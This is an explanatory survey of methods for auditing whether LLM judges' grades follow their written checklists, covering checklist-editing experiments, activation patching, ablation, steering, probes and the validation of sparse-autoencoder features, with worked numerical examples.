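*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) ran that kind of test on 12 open models. One of its four datasets, RiceChem, has 1,233 student answers to chemistry questions, each with a rubric of six to eight entries. The model marks every entry True or False and then states a grade. A fixed rule connects the entries to the grade, so the experimenters know what the grade should be after any edit.

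In this invented example, the rubric has six entries with different weights, and the grade is the sum of the weights of the entries marked True.

| Rubric entry | Weight | Judge's mark | Mark after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the relevant law | 3 | True | True |
| Uses the correct charges | 2 | True | **False** |
| Explains the large jump in energy | 2 | False | False |
| Gives the electron configuration | 1 | True | True |
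| Uses the correct units | 1 | True | True |
| Compares the atomic radii | 1 | False | False |

The judge's own marks give 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The experimenter changes the entry on charges, worth 2 points, to False and asks for the grade again. The grade should fall to 5. An unfaithful judge still answers 7. A judge that answers 6 has responded to the edit but added incorrectly.

RiceChem is simpler because its prompt defines the grade as the number of entries marked True. In one case, Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight entries True and gave a 7. The experimenters then changed the entry on how potential energy relates to ionization energy from True to False. They kept the question and the student's answer in the prompt, placed the edited checklist at the start of the model's reply, and let the model continue from "Final grade". It gave a 6, which matches the edited checklist.

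For each answer i, let mᵢ be the checklist the model filled in, yᵢ the grade it gave, and C(mᵢ) the grade that the rule computes from the checklist. An asterisk marks the edited checklist and the grade that follows it. Agreement before the intervention is

F(ID) = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ],

where N is the number of answers and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. "ID" stands for in-distribution, meaning that the checklist is the model's own. The stricter measure requires agreement both before and after the edit:

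F(Strong) = (1/N) Σ 1[C(mᵢ) = yᵢ and C(mᵢ\*) = yᵢ\*].

A high F(ID) does not show that the grade depends on the checklist. A model could fill in the entries to match a general impression, as with the criterion scores that Bhat and Varma studied. Changing an entry would reveal this, because the grade would stay the same.

These are the RiceChem results for six of the 12 models:

| Model | Agreed before the edit, F(ID) | Agreed after the edit | Agreed both times, F(Strong) |
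|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.70 |

Across all 12 models, F(ID) averages 0.63 and F(Strong) 0.46. Somov and colleagues treat this gap as a sign of unfaithfulness, but F(Strong) can be lower even if the edit doesn't reduce agreement, because it requires the model to agree with its checklist both before and after the edit. Qwen-3 32B agreed with its checklist 85% of the time before the edit and 86% after. If its failures were random counting errors, it would agree both times in about 0.85 × 0.86, or 73%, of cases, and it actually did so in 75%. For the three largest models in the table, the gap is therefore no reason to think that they ignored the edits. Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B, however,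 agreed with the checklist much less often after an edit.

Another of the paper's examples shows how a counting error can look like unfaithfulness. Qwen-3 8B marked only four checklist entries True but gave the student a 6, the score the paper describes that checklist as supporting. When the experimenters replaced it with the correct checklist, which had two True entries, the model gave a 2.

To remove counting from the task, the team let eight of the models pass their entries to a tool that computed the grade. The gap then fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and dataset. On RiceChem, it was at most 0.02 for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B. Much of the original gap therefore came from difficulty in applying the rule. However, the model only has to copy the edited entries into the tool call, so success doesn't show that the checklist would determine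 a grade the model worked out itself.

The models followed edits that made a correct checklist wrong more often than edits that corrected a wrong one, especially on RiceChem and on a dataset of claims about tables. This would matter to a teacher who hoped to fix a grade by fixing the checklist. But the corrections involved only answers whose checklist the model had originally got wrong, and those answers may have been harder, so the difference may not be due only to the direction of the edit.

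Training can make a judge's grade follow its checklist more closely. Training Qwen-3 8B to prefer responses that followed an edited checklist over responses that kept the original grade raised its F(Strong) on RiceChem from 0.52 to 0.73, but its accuracy stayed at 0.30. Following the checklist more closely does not make a grade more accurate if the checklist is wrong.

### Rebuilding a grade from its explanation

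The same question applies to human graders. *Faithfulness Beyond Plausibility* (Talsania, Shah and Dhage, 2026), a paper from a student workshop at the ACL computational linguistics conference, studied 10 expert tutors who graded 100 school essays. Their 400 records contained marks on ten criteria, which added up to a total out of 40. The records also contained written comments and passages the tutors cited as evidence for particular criteria.

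The team reconstructed a score from the criterion marks and cited passages, then removed parts of the explanation and recalculated it. Removing one of three central criteria (description, theme depth or characters) lowered the reconstructed score by about 25% on average. Removing cited passages made little difference. The paper concludes that the passages may mostly be justifications added afterwards.

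The formula largely guarantees this result. For each criterion, it gives every cited passage the same value, the mark divided by the maximum mark, and then averages those values. If a tutor awards 3 out of 4 for description and cites three passages, the average is (0.75 + 0.75 + 0.75)/3 = 0.75. If one passage is removed, the average is still 0.75. It changes only when no passages remain, which makes it zero.

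Some evidence in the records does not depend on this formula. In a regression, the numbers of passages cited for each criterion explained only 16% of the variance in the tutors' total marks. But a tutor may cite four passages because a character is vivid or because the character is unconvincing, so the number of citations would predict the mark poorly even if the passages decided it. The criterion marks are added to give the total, but the study does not establish whether the cited passages influenced either, because no tutor graded an essay again after the team removed something. Talsania and colleagues say that their tests do not identify the causes of the grades.

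### Can written reasoning carry the computation?

Editing a checklist that the judge has written falls between a behavioural audit and a causal audit of the judge's internal computation. The experimenter changes text and observes the output, as in a behavioural audit. But the checklist is a step in the judge's own work, so editing it tests whether the grade depends on that step. Reversing a criterion in the rubric, by contrast, changes the judge's instructions.

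Replacing True with False in the checklist text alters the activations at that word and at many later positions all at once, so we can't tell from the final grade which of those changes mattered. The student's answer also remains available, so attention heads can carry information from it to the position where the judge gives its grade, bypassing the checklist.

An edited checklist can also contradict the answer above it. A model may keep its original grade because the checklist has no effect on its grading, or because it relies on the answer when a checklist entry looks wrong. To test this, Somov and colleagues warned the models that someone might have altered the checklist and told them to follow it in any conflict. On RiceChem, this raised F(Strong) from 0.70 to 0.85 for Qwen3-235B, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.21 for Llama-3.1 8B. Some of the larger model's failures may therefore have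 been reasonable responses to a contradiction.

Written reasoning is arguably better evidence of how a judge decided than an explanation added at the end. A model has a fixed number of layers in which to compute each token, so a long calculation may not fit into a single step. If the model writes down intermediate results, later tokens can build on them, which makes the text part of the computation. The judges tested by Pan and colleagues almost stopped breaking the rule for combining criteria once they could reason first. When a verdict depends on written steps, reading them shows part of how the judge reached it.

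This argument applies only when the verdict depends on the steps. On CRUXEval, another dataset in the study by Somov and colleagues, a model predicts the output of a short Python function after writing out the value of each variable line by line. Qwen3-235B's answers matched its own steps 74% of the time, but matched edited steps only 17% of the time. For the smallest Qwen model, the figure was 26% in both conditions. The team attributes this to capable models' ability to work out the answer directly from the code. If that is right, written steps may become a less reliable guide as judges improve, at least on questions that judges can answer without the steps. The team turned off Qwen's built-in reasoning mode, so these results do not cover judges that reason at length before answering.

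A developer can make a grade depend on the checklist by having a program add up the entries. But the judge still decides whether each entry is True or False. It might mark "uses the correct charges" True because the answer is long and confident, and the program would still count that mark. Flipping the mark cannot reveal why the judge chose it, because the edit comes after the judge's decision. Testing what led to the decision would require intervening on the activations from which the judge produces the mark.

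## How do interventions on a judge's activations work?

Anyone who runs a language model on their own hardware can pause it partway through a prompt, change some of the numbers it has computed (its activations), and let it finish. The prompt stays the same, so if the verdict changes, the edit caused it. Outsiders can do this with open-weight judges but not with models they can only send prompts to.

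There are three main ways to change an activation. In the table, h is the original activation, d is a direction of length one, v is any chosen vector, and α is a number that sets the strength.

| Intervention | New activation | What a change in the verdict indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | the value from another run | these activations carry the difference between the two prompts |
| Zero ablation | 0 | the verdict depends on this component's output |
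| Mean ablation | the average over many prompts | the verdict depends on how that output differs from its average |
| Projection (ablating a direction) | h − (h · d)d | the verdict depends on the activation along d |
| Steering | h + αv | pushing the activations along v can move the verdict |

### Measuring small changes in a verdict

Most interventions shift a rating by much less than a whole point, so the experimenter needs a graded measure of the verdict. A judge that must reply with a number from 1 to 5 gives each number a probability, and the expected rating is the average of the ratings weighted by those probabilities:

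E = Σ r · P(r).

If the probabilities of ratings 1 to 5 are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the expected rating is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 1.6 + 1.0 = 3.5. Moving 0.05 of probability from rating 4 to rating 3 lowers the expected rating to 3.45 but leaves the judge's most likely reply at 4. *Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) and *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) both use the expected rating in studying judges' internals.

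For a judge that replies Yes or No, the usual measure of an intervention's effect is the change in the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer this difference to probabilities because a network's components add to the residual stream, and their contributions to the difference also roughly add up. The same contribution might raise the probability of an answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

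### Patching

Patching needs two prompts that differ in one respect. Vasava and Jiang had GPT-4o insert single errors into summaries of news articles, for example by swapping one person's name for another. They then gave both versions to Themis and Prometheus, two open judges with 8 and 7 billion parameters. The prompt with the original summary is called clean and the one with the error is called corrupt. The procedure is as follows:

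1. Run the judge on the clean prompt, saving its activations and its rating.
2. Run it on the corrupt prompt and record the rating.
3. Run it on the corrupt prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one layer and position with the saved clean one.
4. Let the run finish and compare the new rating with the first two.

The normalised effect is the share of the lost rating that the patch restores:

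effect = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt).

Suppose the expected rating is 4.0 for the clean prompt, 2.0 for the corrupt prompt and 3.5 after the patch. The effect is (3.5 − 2.0) / (4.0 − 2.0) = 0.75, so the patch reversed three quarters of the drop in rating caused by the error. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the value can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A patched rating of 4.5 would give 1.25, and one of 1.5 would give −0.25.

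The formula becomes unreliable when the error barely changes the judge's rating. If the two ratings are 4.00 and 3.98, an intervention that changes the rating by 0.01 counts as an effect of 0.5. Vasava and Jiang therefore dropped every pair whose expected ratings differed by less than 0.05. Only about 25% to 40% of the pairs with readability errors passed this filter, compared with 50% to 70% of the pairs with content errors. Their results describe how the judges process errors that clearly change their ratings, but cannot explain why the other errors had so little effect.

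Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Components that recognise the text as a summary, or that find the rating scale in the instructions, behave the same way in both runs, so patching them changes nothing. Patching also picks up any accidental difference between the prompts, such as a rarer name, along with the intended one, and edits in a behavioural audit have the same problem.

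The effect of a patch also depends on how much of the activation it replaces and how late in the model it is applied. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) took 42 questions about cause and effect that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered wrongly and replaced the entire last-layer activation at the final position with one from another question. After that layer, the model does little more than convert the activation into token probabilities, so this patch largely copies the other run's answer, however the model arrived at it. Adding only the average difference between the paired activations had a small fraction of the effect.

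### Ablation

In zero ablation, the experimenter replaces a component's output with zeros. Vasava and Jiang did this to each of the 1,024 attention heads in each judge, one at a time, while the judge read a corrupt summary. If the rating rose towards its clean level, the head had been lowering it; if the rating fell further, the head had been raising it.

However, zero may be a very unusual value. If one number in a head's output normally lies between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 removes both the variation between answers and a constant part that later layers may depend on. Setting it to its mean of 5 removes only the variation. The mean is therefore usually the better choice for studying how a judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

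Projection removes a single direction d from an activation h and leaves the rest intact. Subtracting (h · d)d from h sets h · d to zero. Subtracting (h · d − m)d instead sets it to its average, m.

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) used projection to remove directions that encode the length of an answer. This changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias the other way, but did not change the judges' agreement with human preferences. The judges' verdicts had depended on the length directions, but removing them did not make the verdicts depend more on quality.

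### Steering

To steer a judge towards a criterion such as accuracy, an experimenter first needs a direction for that criterion in the judge's activations. A common choice is the average activation on accurate answers minus the average on inaccurate ones. *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* (Jin and Harrasse) describes using such a difference to separate questions that need reasoning from questions that need recall, then adding it to strengthen a model's reasoning or removing it to weaken that reasoning.

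*Represented but misread* (2026) uses cross-fitting, steering the model on each text with a direction estimated from other groups of texts. Testing a direction on the texts that produced it would be circular, because the direction would include quirks of those texts.

Researchers can vary α to measure how strongly the direction affects the verdict. If v raises a judge's ratings, they should rise a little with a small positive α, rise more with a larger one, and fall with a negative one. Mukherjee and Sitaram flipped the verdict in about 67% of cases by steering judges along directions for biases such as length.

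Steering shows how a direction can affect a verdict, which may differ from what the direction normally does. Projection is more informative about the direction's normal role, because removing a direction has little effect if the judge's normal activations hardly vary along it.

### Decodability, causal influence and causal use

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims that are easy to confuse. A property is decodable if one can predict it from the judge's activations. The activations have causal influence if changing them changes the verdict. They are in causal use if the judge relied on them to form its own verdict.

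A probe can show that information is decodable from a judge's activations if it beats a suitable baseline. Activations contain thousands of numbers, and Jin and Harrasse warn that a linear classifier can often separate them even when the labels are random. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore trained a second set of probes on shuffled labels. They tested 50 judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, while the probes' predictions matched them 84.6% of the time. After the team removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for those trained on shuffled labels. Surface features accounted for nearly half of the probes' margin over chance, but the activations still contained information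 about the preferred answer.

A judge can represent an answer's accuracy without using it to rate the answer. Suppose a judge's activations consist of two numbers. The first, a, is +1 for an accurate answer and −1 for an inaccurate one. The second, l, is +1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one. The judge's rating is 3 + l.

| Answer | a | l | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, long | +1 | +1 | 4 |
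| Accurate, short | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Inaccurate, long | −1 | +1 | 4 |
| Inaccurate, short | −1 | −1 | 2 |

A probe that reads *a* will identify every accurate answer, although accuracy has no effect on the rating. Setting *a* to zero, or adding 10 to it, leaves all four ratings unchanged. Real models could easily be partly like this, because they learn to represent many properties of text while learning to predict it, and a judge needs only some of those properties for its verdict.

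An experimenter doesn't know in advance which number represents accuracy and has to estimate a direction from examples. Suppose seven in eight of the accurate examples are long, and seven in eight of the inaccurate ones are short. The difference between the average activations is then (2, 1.5), which becomes (0.8, 0.6) when rescaled to length one. This direction separates accurate from inaccurate answers perfectly, because its dot products with the activations in the table are 1.4 and 0.2 for accurate answers, and −0.2 and −1.4 for inaccurate ones. Steering along it with α = 1 adds 0.6 to l, so the rating rises by 0.6. A direction labelled "accuracy" can therefore work perfectly as a probe and change the rating when steered, even though the rating depends only on length.

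*Causal Tongue-Tie* gives an example of real models whose use of a representation seems to depend on the form of the question. A probe read the direction of cause and effect from the models' activations with at least 0.94 accuracy. The models were almost always right when they had to choose between options A and B, but often gave a confident wrong answer when they had to say Yes or No about the same kind of relation. Evidence that a judge uses a feature under one answer format may therefore not hold under another.

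Mukherjee and Sitaram say they have shown decodability and causal influence but not causal use. To show causal use, a study would have to intervene on values the judge computed itself, for instance by swapping them between runs, and rule out other properties that accompany those values as the cause.

### Necessary and sufficient components

The procedure above puts a clean activation into a corrupt run. If the rating recovers, that activation is sufficient to restore it. The reverse experiment puts a corrupt activation into a clean run, and if the rating falls, the clean activation was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two experiments can give quite different results.

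Suppose attention head A checks the name of a drug and head B checks its dose. Both are wrong in the corrupt prompt. The judge might need a match signal from both heads to give a high rating, or from only one.

| How the judge combines the heads | Clean A in the corrupt run | Corrupt A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both | rating stays low | rating falls |
| Needs either one | rating rises | rating stays high |

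An experimenter who tried only one of these patches could wrongly conclude that head A doesn't matter. The same is true of head B.

A component can be sufficient to restore the rating even if it does little of the computation itself. If a neuron near the end of the network combines the signals from both heads, copying its clean value restores the rating even though neither head has changed, because that value already contains the result of what the heads computed in the clean run.

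### Direct effects, indirect effects and attribution

A component can affect the verdict directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, or indirectly, by changing what later components do. For example, a head might add 0.2 to the difference between the Yes and No logits, while a later MLP responds to the head's output by adding another 0.8. Removing the head then lowers the difference by 1.0, of which 0.8 is indirect. Path patching separates the two routes by changing the head's output only in the input to one chosen later component.

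Exact interventions take a lot of compute because each component needs its own run. Vasava and Jiang used about 400 GPU-hours to ablate every head in their two judges. Researchers often start with attribution, an estimate that takes less compute and has two common kinds.

Direct logit attribution multiplies each component's output by the direction in the residual stream that separates the possible verdicts. The method needs only one run, but it measures only the direct effect. In the example above, it would attribute 0.2 to the head and miss the other 0.8.

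Attribution patching estimates the total effect from a gradient, which measures how fast the verdict changes when an activation changes slightly. The estimate for each component is

(clean activation − corrupt activation) · gradient.

Two forward runs and one backward pass give estimates for every component. Feldhus and colleagues apply the same idea to connections between components. The estimate assumes that the verdict changes linearly, which it often doesn't. Suppose a unit outputs 0 until its input exceeds 1, and then its output rises at the same rate as the input. If the input is 0 in the corrupt run and 2 in the clean run, patching in the clean input raises the unit's output by 1. But the gradient at an input of 0 is zero, so the estimated effect is also zero. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends using attribution to find promising components and then confirming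 them by exact patching.

Mukherjee and Sitaram checked direct logit attribution against knockouts in 41 judges. The correlation between the two rankings of components was only 0.31, and it was below 0.5 for 95% of the judges. Attribution was highest around layer 30, while knockouts had their largest effects around layer 18. The two methods probably disagreed because 82% of the biased effect was indirect, which direct attribution cannot detect. Direct attribution alone is therefore weak evidence about which components drive a judge's verdicts. The comparison did not cover the gradient method, which does include indirect effects.

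### Controls

Large changes to a network can affect its output for reasons unrelated to what v represents. A steering experiment should therefore also add random vectors of the same length as v, and v should change the rating much more than they do. This test is fairly easy to pass, because a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model represents. Comparing v with the direction for another real property, such as formality, is a harder test.

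The equivalent check for ablation is to remove random components. Mukherjee and Sitaram studied position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Ablating the heads that contributed most to this bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while ablating random heads reduced it by about 3%. A check of this kind also showed that one of their earlier results was an artefact. They had found a correlation of about 0.97 between attribution and causal effect in models that output a score directly, but the corrected figure was 0.32.

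An ablation may also damage abilities unrelated to judging, so testing the altered model on other tasks is useful. Feldhus and colleagues set to zero a group of components that several judging tasks shared. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical knowledge questions dropped from 78% to 48%, which suggests serious general damage, though removing random groups of the same size lowered it further, to an average of 20%. That comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because guessing among four options would give 25%, so the random ablations had effectively broken the model. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy was 18% after removing the judging components and 56% after removing random ones.

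Finally, the experimenter should check that the judge still gives a valid rating. Researchers usually calculate the expected rating after rescaling the probabilities of the five ratings to sum to 1, so the result still looks reasonable even if an intervention leaves the model with only a 2% chance of producing any rating.

Damage of this kind can look like a successful patch. A broken judge that gave all five ratings the same probability would have an expected rating of 3.0. In the earlier example, where the corrupt rating was 2.0 and the clean rating was 4.0, this would count as an effect of 0.5 even though the patch restored nothing. Vasava and Jiang discarded cases in which the clean run gave little probability to the ratings, and applying the same check to the patched run would detect a broken judge. The risk grows with the strength of the intervention. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*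 (2026) cites earlier reports that stronger changes to the residual stream degrade a model's text.

### Activations that the model would never produce

An intervention can put a network into a state that no prompt would produce, and its effect may then reveal little about how the network normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this happens with several common methods, including some that only copy in values the network produces naturally.

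Suppose natural activations have two coordinates and all lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre. It lies outside the circle, so it is not a natural activation.

Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't use on real inputs. With a pernicious divergence, the intervention may produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

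Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether one can tell when an intervention succeeds only by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could determine the answer once an intervention changed the activations. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, so they knew which successful interventions depended on them.

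The distance from an altered activation to the nearest natural ones did not reveal these false successes. On a pronoun-choice task, its AUC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so the false successes tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. A better test limited later units to the values they take in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test gave AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway pushed individual units outside their normal range, but it was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

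This casts doubt on a safeguard in *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score answers for use in training. The library flags patched activations that are far from natural ones, then labels them pernicious if the patch has a large effect and harmless if the effect is small. But patching a component the model really uses also has a large effect, so this rule cannot separate real pathways from hidden ones.

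In models that Liu and Chen had not altered, the problem was usually rare. At most 0.8% of successful interventions in GPT-2 and the Pythia models relied on individual units working outside their normal range. The exception was a method that trains a direction until patching it gives the desired answer. When Liu and Chen prevented this method from using the directions most likely to carry the real information, about 30% of its successes on one grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B relied on units outside their normal range. These experiments tested grammar and pronouns, so the rate for judges could differ.

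The risk seems greatest when researchers optimise a direction to change the verdict. A direction taken from natural differences between answers is safer, especially if the steering is modest. If h · d ranges from −2 to 3 on real answers, steering a judge to 2.5 tests a state it might enter, but steering it to 20 does not.

### Components that compensate for each other

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if other components compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which have little effect until an experimenter disables the head normally responsible for the task. In one study they cite, later components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, a phenomenon known as the Hydra effect. If a head normally adds 1.0 to the difference between Yes and No and its backup restores 0.7, the measured loss is only 0.3.

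Later components can compensate for an ablated one, so ablating an "accuracy" component may barely change a judge's ratings even if the judge was using it. One can also ablate the suspected backups, although each additional ablation takes the network further from its normal state. Alternatively, one can hold the later components at their values from the original run. This prevents compensation but also blocks the component's ordinary indirect effects, and most of the biased effect was indirect in the judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram studied.

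## When does an internal feature count as the criterion a rubric names?

An experimenter can show that a direction in a judge's activations affects its verdict without knowing what the direction represents. The network contains only numbers, and people or other language models later label some of them with words from the rubric, such as "accuracy". If they give that label to a feature that tracks a confident tone, an otherwise careful experimenter will conclude that the judge relies on accuracy when it relies on tone.

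Most research on whether such labels are correct concerns SAE features in models that are not acting as judges. Labels in a particular judge could be wrong more or less often than in the models studied.

### Finding a candidate

One candidate for an accuracy feature is the difference between the average activations on accurate and inaccurate answers, but that direction includes every systematic difference between the two groups. The same risk appears in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026), which contrasts 1,000 high-reward solutions with 1,000 low-reward ones as stand-ins for good and bad reasoning. The high-reward solutions were also longer, and the paper identifies completeness as a confound. A feature that separates the two groups may only indicate that a solution is finished. Pairs of answers that differ in a single fact reduce this problem,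 though they take more work to write.

A supervised probe can learn to ignore confidence if its training data include plenty of hedged accurate answers and confident inaccurate ones. Without such examples, training does not penalize the probe for using confidence, because confidence helps predict the labels.

Researchers have to search through an SAE's thousands of features to find one that fits a criterion. Suppose they search 16,384 features for one that ranks 8 accurate answers above 8 inaccurate ones. There are 12,870 ways to choose which 8 of the 16 answers rank highest, so a feature unrelated to accuracy has about a 1 in 12,870 chance of separating them correctly. Among 16,384 unrelated features, about 1.3 would do so on average. Real SAE features are zero on most texts, which changes the exact figure, but researchers who pick a feature this way still need to test it on new answers.

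When the criterion is known in advance, supervised methods have often done better than SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites studies in which ordinary probes classified texts more accurately than probes on SAE features, and differences of averages steered models better than SAE features did. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the steering result, reporting that well-chosen SAE features can outperform simple baselines. A probe or a difference of averages seems the natural place to start for a criterion that the rubric names. SAEs are more useful for finding properties that nobody thought to label.

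### "Accurate" or "sounds confident"?

A feature that represents accuracy should respond to accuracy across topics and wordings but not to properties that usually accompany it, and it should affect the judge in the way its label implies. Confidence is hard to rule out because people who know a subject tend to write about it confidently, and the judge was trained on their writing.

In this invented example, an experimenter measures three candidate features on four kinds of answer.

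| Answer | Feature A | Feature B | Feature C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, confident | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accurate, hedged | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Inaccurate, confident | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Inaccurate, hedged | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose feature A tracks accuracy, feature B tracks confidence, and feature C is active only when an answer is both accurate and confident. In a test set where 90% of the accurate answers but only 10% of the inaccurate ones are confident, the AUC for telling accurate from inaccurate answers is 1.00 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.95 for C. All three look like good accuracy features, and the passages on which each is strongest are mostly accurate answers. If the experimenter uses equal numbers of all four combinations of accuracy and confidence, the AUCs become 1.00, 0.50 and 0.75.

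The four kinds of answer are hard to write because adding a hedge can also change whether a claim is true. Varying the tone around the claim is safer, for example by adding "I'm fairly new to this" or "as any specialist knows".

A supposed accuracy feature may also track familiarity, meaning how closely a claim resembles what people usually write, because a judge without access to sources can recognise an error only from what it learned in training. Experimenters can separate accuracy from familiarity by including surprising true claims and popular false ones. Testing on new subjects also helps, since a feature found with medical answers might respond to correct doses but do nothing on a history question.

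The remaining test is to change the feature. The experimenter can ask the judge, in separate runs, to rate how accurate, clear and polite an answer is and how confident it sounds. Strengthening an accuracy feature should raise the accuracy rating much more than the others. If it raises accuracy by 0.8 and the other three ratings by an average of 0.1, its effect on accuracy is eight times its average effect on the others. If all four ratings rise equally, "general approval" would be a better label for the feature.

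### Features that miss their own concept

A feature's strongest examples show texts that activate it, but not similar texts that don't. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, therefore measured how reliably features activate on similar new texts. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated it, asked for 10 similar ones, and counted how many of these also activated it.

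In an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it, so poor imitation explains little of the result.

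The 6% share excludes about 79% of this SAE's features, which Tian and colleagues had to leave out before testing. Some were active too rarely to supply 15 examples, and others stopped activating on their own examples once the team shortened them. The team also found that average sensitivity declined as SAEs got wider. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "mathematics" fails to activate because a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. Accuracy could plausibly split in a similar way, into features for wrong dates, wrong doses and invented quotations. Removing only a feature labelled "factual error" would then leave part of the judge's representation of errors in place.

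Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, studied an extreme form of this failure in a small synthetic network, where the correct answer is known. The network compressed 32 artificial properties into 8 numbers and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained a good SAE and a deliberately degraded one on these activations, each with 128 features, and matched each property to the SAE feature with the closest decoder direction.

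A feature with a closely matching direction may still never activate, because the encoder separately determines when it does. Bal presented each property on its own in 500 samples, and 17 of the 22 matched features in the degraded SAE never activated, compared with 2 of 22 in the good one. Setting such a feature to zero changes nothing because it is already zero, and Bal calls it causally inert. The other matches in the good SAE were mostly excellent. Across all 22 matches in that SAE, removing the matched feature typically reduced its property about 169 times as much as it changed the others.

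The figure of 17 in 22 overstates the risk for anyone who first checks the quality of the match. The paper's abstract describes these features as passing the usual threshold, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 between the two directions. But only about 11% of the properties (2 or 3 of the 22) had a match that good in the degraded SAE, and the paper names only one inert feature above the threshold. When Bal repeated the experiment with stricter control of randomness, 18 features in the degraded SAE passed the threshold, and 3 of them were inert. In the good SAE, 2 of 22 were inert, as before. The failure rate among closely matched features was therefore 9% to 17% in the repeated runs.

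The inert features in those runs had cosines of 0.986 or higher, so a stricter cutoff would not have excluded them. In almost every case, the network had stored two properties at opposite ends of one direction. The SAE learned a single feature for that direction, and because feature strengths cannot be negative, the feature was active for one property and inactive for the other. Pushing the feature in the negative direction still strengthened that second property and had very little effect on anything else.

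If a judge stores "accurate" and "inaccurate" as opposites, an SAE might learn one feature that is active only on inaccurate answers. Zeroing that feature would not affect the scores of accurate answers, so an experimenter might conclude that the judge ignores accuracy when scoring them, even though steering along the same direction could change those scores a great deal. This is a reason to record whether a feature is active on the answers under test before trying to remove it.

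Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with 83 hand-written concepts. Only 7 had a reasonable match, even with the matching threshold lowered to 0.5, and 1 of the 7 was inert. A single feature was the closest match for 8 different concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so being the closest match means little by itself. The GPT-2 counts are small and come from one layer of one model, and the synthetic results come from one training run per SAE. These results show that the failure occurs, but not how often it occurs in judges.

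### Do readable features have the effects their labels predict?

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu et al., 2025) compared 90 SAEs trained on three models with roughly 2 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers scored interpretability by having a language model describe features from examples and then predict which other passages would activate them. They scored steering by strengthening features while a model was writing and having a language model rate whether the text expressed the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

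SAEs with more interpretable features tended to steer slightly better (rank correlation, Kendall's τ = 0.30). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair steered better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's next-token probabilities when strengthened. This greatly improved steering, and the link with interpretability disappeared.

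The study compared whole SAEs, so an individual feature with a good label may still be a good choice for steering. The task was also to make a model write about a concept, which differs from changing a score. Still, a high interpretability score does not replace testing what a feature does.

Simple features can have the effect one would expect. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to a single word and its variants. They set these features to zero in every layer of seven combinations of model and sparse autoencoder. In 178 of the 208 layers, the model's score for the corresponding word fell by a statistically significant amount.

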